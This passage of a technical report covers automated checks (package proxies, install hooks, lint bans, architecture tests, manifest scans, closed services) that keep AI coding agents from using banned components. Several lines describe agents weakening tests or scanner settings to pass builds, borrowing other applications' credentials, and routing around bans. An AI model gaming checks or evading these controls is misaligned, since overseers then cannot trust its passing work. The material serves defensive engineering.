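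Two shorter accounts describe similar arrangements. In an article promoting its own product, Asana describes AI security guidance that teams receive before they start a design, with a human check at each phase. OWASP (2026) scheduled a conference talk on using AI for a first pass over design documents when review teams can no longer read each one from scratch.

The review must continue beyond the design, as Dropbox's experience shows. Breitenbach and Mishra examined 150 security design reviews and the pull requests that followed. Only 12% of those pull requests linked back to the review. In the 79 pairs with reliable dates, the median gap between review and pull request was about five weeks. Some past security incidents arose because the code did not enforce a requirement recorded in a design review.

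Dropbox built a system that finds the relevant review when a pull request opens and compares it with the code. A smaller company could get some of this benefit by storing the component table beside the design and linking to it from each pull request.

### Judging the rest of the design

Reviewers can use the EPIC framework to assess whether the design is clear and complete, which a component table does not show. Claudino and colleagues derived the framework from the highest-scoring specs and plans in their study. It has 40 practices in ten dimensions, grouped into four categories.

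| Category | Dimensions | A question for the expenses design |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Unambiguous, singular, verifiable | Does it mark undecided points, such as where receipts are stored? |
| Precise | Dependency control, complete | What happens to a claim if the sign-in service is down? |
| Interpretable | Conforming, consistent, comprehensible | Do the spec, design and task list use the same name for each service? |
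| Compartmentalized | Scope discipline, implementation-planning information | Has a design choice, such as limits by pay grade, slipped into the requirements? |

Dependency control is the most useful dimension for reviewing components. It includes declaring the assumptions, dependencies and constraints behind a requirement, linking them to the tasks they affect, and stating what should happen if a dependency fails.

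In interviews with 15 practitioners, a majority endorsed each practice. Fourteen agreed that a plan should state its technical context, and one said that an agent might otherwise choose a different technology. However, one participant thought several practices were unnecessary because agents now work these things out themselves.

The researchers also packaged EPIC as instructions for coding agents. In review mode, an agent scores each dimension from 0 to 3 and cites passages to support the score. The researchers have not measured how reliable these scores are, so the cited passages are probably more useful to a reviewer than the numbers.

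### Matching the review to the risk

Thorough review could use up much of the time that agents save. Fukuda and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,546 software projects in finance and insurance, in which teams building new systems spent an average of 5.5 hours per thousand lines of code reviewing architectural design documents. At that rate, reviewing the design document for a 10,000-line expenses service would take 55 hours, and an agent could write the program in far less time.

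In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that requiring people to review all agent-written code creates a bottleneck and provides no real assurance, because tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible. The paper presents no new experiment, but the neglected instruction files in the study by Yang and colleagues support that part of the argument. Monperrus proposes that agents review most changes, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code subject to regulation. Many choices in a new design fall into one of those groups and would still need human approval.

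Lijo's model of checking helps show where a person's time is well spent. Suppose an error that is present takes κ minutes to find, on average, and R minutes to fix, and that c minutes are lost if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it leads to 600 minutes of work. The threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%, so if 3% of components are disallowed, a manual check is worthwhile for components that would take this long to replace. But if having an agent replace Moment.js later takes 60 minutes, the threshold is 5 / 50, or 10%, and a manual check isn't worth the time, though a script can still do it. The formula assumes a simple relationship between time spent and errors found, and it works poorly for the salary API, where much of the harm falls on employees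 and cannot be measured in minutes.

A company could turn this into three levels of review.

| What the design contains | Review |
|---|---|
| Only components that exactly match allowed entries and uses | Script |
| A package or service with no entry | Script and second model, then the team that maintains the register |
| Sign-in, encryption, personal data, a restricted API or a request for an exception | A named person, before coding starts |

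The agent that wrote the design should not choose the level of review, since it may treat a sign-in feature as routine. Fixed triggers for review are safer. Konrad and colleagues suggest rules such as requiring review for any new database, along with a short statement of what each choice adds to the system. Even people recognise some sensitive work too late. At Dropbox, about 15% of design reviews began after the code was written.

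With these levels, people need to make only a few decisions about the expenses design, mainly about sign-in, encryption, the pay grade and access to receipts. Even the half hour per design used in the calculation is far less time than the company would need to match every past claim to a new employee number after the old sign-in service closed.

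## Automatic checks on packages, imports and service calls

The approved design for the expenses service names Luxon, the current sign-in service and the claim-limit lookup, but the agent may still use other components when it writes the code. Dang and colleagues found that agents broke about a third of the applicable rules even when the rules were in a local file. A company therefore also needs checks that work whether or not the agent has read the rules. These checks can run when the agent installs a package, writes code or proposes a merge, and when the finished program calls another service.

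### Package proxies and install hooks

A package proxy is a company server that stands between developers' machines and public registries such as npm. Package managers request every package from the proxy, which fetches those that meet the company's rules and blocks the rest. The rules can cover a package's name, version, licence or known vulnerabilities.

A proxy handles every download, so it also covers indirect dependencies, which the agent never chose. Datadog Security Labs used a similar filter on the engineer's own machine. The filter blocked the deprecated multer release and esbuild, a vulnerable dependency of the vite package.

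A proxy has no information about why a project needs a package. The expenses company lets older applications install Moment.js for bug fixes but forbids it in new ones, and the proxy can apply that rule only if each project has its own credentials. The proxy also can't stop an agent from using a copy already stored on the machine, or from downloading one directly from the public registry unless the company's network blocks that route.

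A bare "403 Forbidden" includes no reason or replacement, so the agent might write its own date functions, as agents often write their own code. The refusal message should name the replacement, Luxon, and the team that can grant an exception.

*YUL* provides this kind of feedback slightly earlier, through a hook. A hook is a program that the agent software runs before it saves a file or executes a command. In the paper's example, an agent tries to save a manifest with an old version of NumPy. The hook blocks the save and returns the message "outdated dependencies, use these versions instead: numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4". When the agent tries again, the hook checks the new attempt too. An update bot would find the old version only after the agent had pushed it, and by then the agent would probably have installed and run it.

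The researchers tested the hook on 60 tasks, with three runs per task. Without it, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose something other than the latest release in 42 of 146 usable runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). For each agent, 30 of those runs involved GitHub Actions, an automated build service, where both agents always wrote an old version. In the other ecosystems, the rates were 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. With the hook, Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it first chose an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54.

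A company copying this rule would be safer if the hook required the version in the company's component register instead of the latest release. The agents sometimes chose an older release deliberately, for compatibility. A new release can also be malicious, which is why OWASP recommends blocking packages below a minimum age. A hook that always required the latest version could have steered agents towards the malicious axios releases of March 2026.

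### Banned imports and calls

Once a package is installed, the next opportunity to catch it is in the code. A linter is a program that searches source code for forbidden patterns and reports the file and line. The Apache Software Foundation has a linter rule against Moment.js in Superset, its open-source tool for charts and dashboards. Without the link at the end of its message, the rule is:

```js
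{
  name: 'moment',
  message: 'Please use the dayjs library instead of moment.js.'
}
```

This is a setting for *no-restricted-imports*, a rule in the widely used JavaScript linter ESLint. The linter includes the message in its error, so an agent that runs it after an edit sees both the fault and the name of the replacement. The rule can also ban a single named item from a package. Superset's configuration bans `supersetTheme` this way, although the project freely uses the rest of the library it comes from.

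The ESLint rule matches exact names, so a ban on `moment` does not cover `moment/locale/fr`, which loads French date formats, unless the project adds a pattern for it. The rule also checks only static imports, which name a module in advance, and not code that loads a module while the program runs. Biome's *noRestrictedDependencies* checks both kinds of loading, but its list comes from a public project that suggests better alternatives to packages, and by default it reports a match only as information.

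Ready-made rules rarely fit a company's register. React Doctor's *no-moment* recommends date-fns or dayjs and does not flag `moment-timezone`, which depends on Moment.js. Semgrep's *moment-deprecated* suggests dayjs and also reports at the information level. At the expenses company, an agent that followed either rule would replace Moment.js with one of these libraries instead of Luxon. The company needs to write its own message and set the rule to fail the build.

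A linter can search for internal services in the same way. It will find `login-old.corp.example` in the code or settings, but not an address that the program assembles from several pieces of text. It can also find a call to the salary API but can't determine the call's purpose, so the payroll team's own program needs an exemption.

### Architecture tests

An import ban examines one statement at a time, whereas an architecture test maps which parts of a program import which others and compares the result with rules such as "only the `identity` folder may use a sign-in client". For example, if the expenses code imports the module `new_sign_in`, and that module imports `corp-login`, the old service's client package, the test can report the whole chain.

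OpenAI used such tests on an internal product of about a million lines of code, all of which Codex wrote. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how code in each business area is divided into fixed layers, which may depend on one another in only one direction. Shared functions such as sign-in enter through a single interface. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for repairing the code. Lopopolo doesn't report how often the tests catch violations or how often the agent then repairs the code correctly.

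An architecture test can pass code that breaks the rules, because it checks only the dependencies its tool detects. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) compared ten tools on Java test code with 34 types of dependency. On average, they detected 77% of the dependencies in the test code and 72% of those in part of FreeMind, an open-source program. Ten types were especially hard to detect. The tools may have improved since 2017, and the test code deliberately included unusual dependencies, so the 77% average can't be used to predict how reliably a tool would detect an ordinary import of `corp-login`.

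### Turning a context file into checks

Somebody has to write these rules in a form that a program can use, but many projects have only a context file in plain English. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that converts such files into checks.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement and sorts it into one of four kinds. Claude Code then writes a check, tries it on the project and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can edit or disable any check before it takes effect.

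Sharma illustrates the four kinds with rules from the context file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

| Kind of rule | Example | How ContextCov checks it | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Never run `npm run compile` | A small program intercepts `npm` commands | The command does not run, and the agent gets the reason |
| Code pattern | Leave out unnecessary brackets around a parameter | A program searches the structure of the code | The agent gets the file, line and a suggested fix |
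| Project structure | Keep files under `workbench/` in one of four subfolders | A program checks file locations and imports | The agent gets the rule and a better location |
| Judgement | Do not use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change and the rule | The agent gets a warning, but nothing stops it |

Rules that need judgement produce only warnings because the model may be wrong. The restriction on the salary API would belong in this group, since it depends on what the expenses service does with the data. For a new application, the company could avoid the need for judgement by banning every call to the API's address.

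ContextCov interprets vague instructions strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm, whereas a missed violation stays in the code. But if a rule against Moment.js omitted the exception for bug fixes in older applications, strict checking would block those permitted fixes.

The evaluation used 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent had a context file in all three conditions. In one it got no feedback, in another Claude Opus 4.5 criticised its work, and in the third it got the results of ContextCov's checks. Both kinds of feedback could continue for up to five rounds.

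| | No feedback | Criticism from a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | None | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time to produce feedback | None | 133.7 seconds | 27.7 seconds |
| Average text sent to a model for feedback | None | 19,455 characters | 6,292 characters |
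| Average total time per task | 327.9 seconds | 461.4 seconds | 422.4 seconds |

The 88.3% is the share of finished changes with no detected violation, not the share of rules that the agent followed. All the violations in the remaining changes concerned code patterns, rather than forbidden commands or the project's structure.

This result is biased towards ContextCov, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its changes. The checks also reported some false violations. Human reviewers examined 384 violations reported in the projects' existing code and found that only 82.8% were real. A model wrote the experiment's context files from the projects' documentation and settings, so the experiment does not show how well ContextCov handles the vaguer files that developers write.

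Another reason to doubt the 50.3% is that the paper reports identical results for those changes, 151 clean ones and an average of 1.01 violations, whether the checks or the critic model scored them. One set of figures may be a copying error, so the 67.0% without feedback is the safer comparison.

The increase in fixed bugs is uncertain. The difference from each of the other conditions is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031 and p = 0.046), but neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Still, the checks did not seem to make the agent worse at fixing bugs overall.

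### Scanning the manifest before merge

When the agent opens a pull request, a scanner can compare the packages in it with the component register and a vulnerability database. The scanner should read the lock file as well as the manifest. If the manifest lists only `moment-timezone`, the lock file still shows that Moment.js comes with it. The scanner can also find packages that reached the project without passing through the proxy.

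OWASP recommends failing the build when a package has a known vulnerability. It also recommends flagging unexpected changes to lock files, because reviewers focused on the requested feature tend to overlook them.

A scanner can detect only vulnerabilities that are public when it runs, so the company also needs to scan merged code regularly. Internal services are not listed in these files, so the scan would miss both the old sign-in service and the salary API.

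The agent can read a failed scan and push a correction, but the scan report must include the name of the package that brought in the banned one. An agent that reads only "remove `moment`" may not find `moment` in the manifest if another package brought it in. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make a build pass by deleting or weakening tests, so an agent might also change the scanner's settings. A named person should have to approve any change to the scanner or its list of exceptions.

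Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's team kept checks that can block a merge to a minimum because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This reasoning may hold for a date library, but it is less convincing for sign-in, which is much harder to replace later.

### Services that refuse new clients

The last check can run in the old sign-in service itself. The identity team could give each application that used the service on 1 January 2026 its own credentials, then set the service to reject all other callers. This would block a new application even if its code contained no banned package or recognisable address.

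This is stronger than an instruction because it works even if the agent never receives the rule, loses it during a long session or doesn't follow it. One change also covers every project, programming language and agent, as well as people who write code by hand.

Blocking new applications from the old service also exposes the mistake during testing. The original expenses design passed its tests because the old service still accepted its requests. If the service had refused them, the sign-in test would have failed and the agent would have had a reason to look for the replacement. This works only if the test environment enforces the same client list. If the agent tests against an imitation of the service, the refusal may not appear until release.

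The error message should include the new service's address and the steps for registering with it. Otherwise the agent may try to use another application's credentials or write its own password system.

Switching off the old service is an even stronger measure, because an agent that copies old code calling it gets an error at once. But the company must first move every existing application to the new service. It can close the old service to new clients much sooner, so that the number of applications to move stops growing.

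Owners can also warn users before withdrawing a component. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, did this for the scripts that volunteers write for its wikis. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Encourage maintainers of gadgets and user scripts to migrate away*, Moment.js would start logging messages in the browser's developer console. The notice suggested alternatives and linked to a search for affected scripts.

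Someone could get around a client list by giving the expenses service the old travel-booking application's credentials or by sending the service's requests through that application. The payroll team could likewise restrict the salary API to its own program, but the API could not detect whether that program later used the data for another purpose.

### What gets past the checks

The table shows how the checks would handle five ways around a ban, assuming each check has the right entry and the new application has no exemption.

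| What the agent does | Package proxy | Import or address ban | Architecture test | Manifest scan | Closed sign-in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs `moment-timezone`, which brings in Moment.js | Caught | Missed | Usually missed | Caught in the lock file | Does not apply |
| Puts a new module around `corp-login` | Caught | Caught inside the module | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Copies the source code of `corp-login` into the project | Missed | Caught only if the copied code contains the address | Missed | Missed | Caught |
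| Builds the old service's address while the program runs | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes its own password system | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A wrapper is harder to detect when it runs as a separate application. If the travel-booking application signs people in for other programs, the expenses service never contacts the old service itself. The old service receives a request from a client on its list, and the checks on the expenses code find only a call to an internal application. The company would need to forbid existing clients from passing on requests for other programs, and someone would have to look for unusual traffic.

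Copying code from public libraries also causes problems. If an agent copies a few date functions from Moment.js into the project, the package's name doesn't appear in the manifest or the imports. A vulnerability scanner that works from package names can't match the copy to later advisories.

A ban on package names cannot detect a home-made password system, because such a system has no package name to match. The company could instead use a linter to flag any application outside the identity team that creates a password field in a database or calls a password-hashing function. The linter's list of hashing functions must include those built into the language, which Codex used instead of the bcrypt library in Ong and Vikati's test. A person should check the matches, because some will be harmless, such as a form that sends a password to the approved service.

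A general ban on home-made code would be a mistake. Lopopolo's team had Codex write a helper for running several tasks at once because a general package did not fit as well with the team's monitoring. The team also makes it a rule to prefer shared code over separate helpers in each part of the program. Special checks are easier to justify for functions such as sign-in and encryption, where a home-made version can do serious harm.

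Bans can also push agents to write their own replacements for banned packages, the one workaround that every check in the table misses. If a proxy blocks a sign-in package without offering an alternative, the easiest way for the agent to finish its task may be to write its own password code. A fall in the use of banned packages is therefore not enough to show that a ban works, and the company should also count home-made replacements.

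### Introducing a ban when existing code breaks it

A new ban can block all work on an older project. In Ghimire and Damian's study, the project that banned MUI already had 132 imports of it. Another project had 107 imports of Go's `encoding/json` package that broke its rule on the first day, and still had 107 at the end of the study. If these imports made the build fail, developers would probably switch the check off.

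The company can record the existing uses and block new ones:

1. Run the check without blocking anything, and save the number of uses in each file.
2. Make the build fail if a pull request adds a use that is not in the record.
3. Reduce the recorded number whenever someone removes a use, so that it cannot return unnoticed.
4. Give each remaining use an owner and the end date from the component register.

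If the MUI project had kept such a record, the recorded number would have fallen from 132 to 74 by the end of the study. A pull request that then raised it to 75 would have failed.

The record should identify files rather than line numbers, because line numbers change whenever someone edits the code above them. It should also allow for moved code. Ghimire and Damian's program followed renamed files and did not count an import as new if the same commit removed it elsewhere. Otherwise, a developer who tidied an old file would appear to have broken the rule.

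Counting imports can miss new uses of a package, because a file that already imports Moment.js can call it fifty more times without another import. The check could also count calls, although a permitted bug fix may sometimes need a new call.

Exempting whole groups of files is simpler but leaves more code unchecked. Superset's configuration, for instance, turns off its import bans in test files and in the example files that display parts of the interface. Developers do not have to rewrite those files, but an agent that reads them may still copy Moment.js into new code. The agent should need a person's approval to add entries to the record or to disable the rule with a comment in the code.

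Somebody also has to remove the existing uses. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the architecture violations that tools detected were gone four months later, and architects often changed the planned architecture instead of the code. They also cite a team that ran the check in its automated build and fixed the violations it found before each release. The settings differed, so the build check may not explain the whole difference, but it does show people violations while they are still working on the code.

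### What catching a mistake costs at each stage

No study appears to have measured the cost of catching the same unwanted component at design, installation, merge and release. The available measurements cover different kinds of work, so they can't be combined into a ratio of costs between stages.

| Stage | Available measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Reviewers spent 5.5 hours per thousand lines of code on architectural design documents, in the data that Fukuda and colleagues cite | The time needed to check components alone |
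| Installation | After a block, agents moved to the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs that needed it, according to *YUL* | This is a success rate, not a cost |
| Coding | Tasks took 94.5 seconds longer on average with ContextCov than without feedback, according to Sharma | The work of creating and maintaining the checks |
| Merge | Checking a finished contribution against a project's policies took 120 to 215 milliseconds, according to Dang and colleagues | The time needed to correct a violation |
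| Release | None found for replacing a component | Changes to code and data, and the work of other teams |

By a rough estimate from Sharma's figures, ContextCov adds about 7.9 hours of running time during coding across 300 tasks, or 94.5 seconds per task. It produced 265 changes with no detected violation, compared with 201 without feedback, so each of the 64 additional changes took about 7.4 minutes of added running time. This is the agent's time, not a person's, and the estimate assumes ContextCov's own checks are right.

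Lopopolo reports that the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code that agents had already added to the project. Later, background agents searched for violations and proposed corrections, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not separate unwanted components from other problems or cover the work of correcting stored data.

These measurements support running automatic checks early and often, because the checks take little time. They do not measure how much money a company saves when a person finds the retired sign-in service in the design instead of after release. A company could find out by recording when someone discovers each violation and how many hours each affected team spends correcting it.
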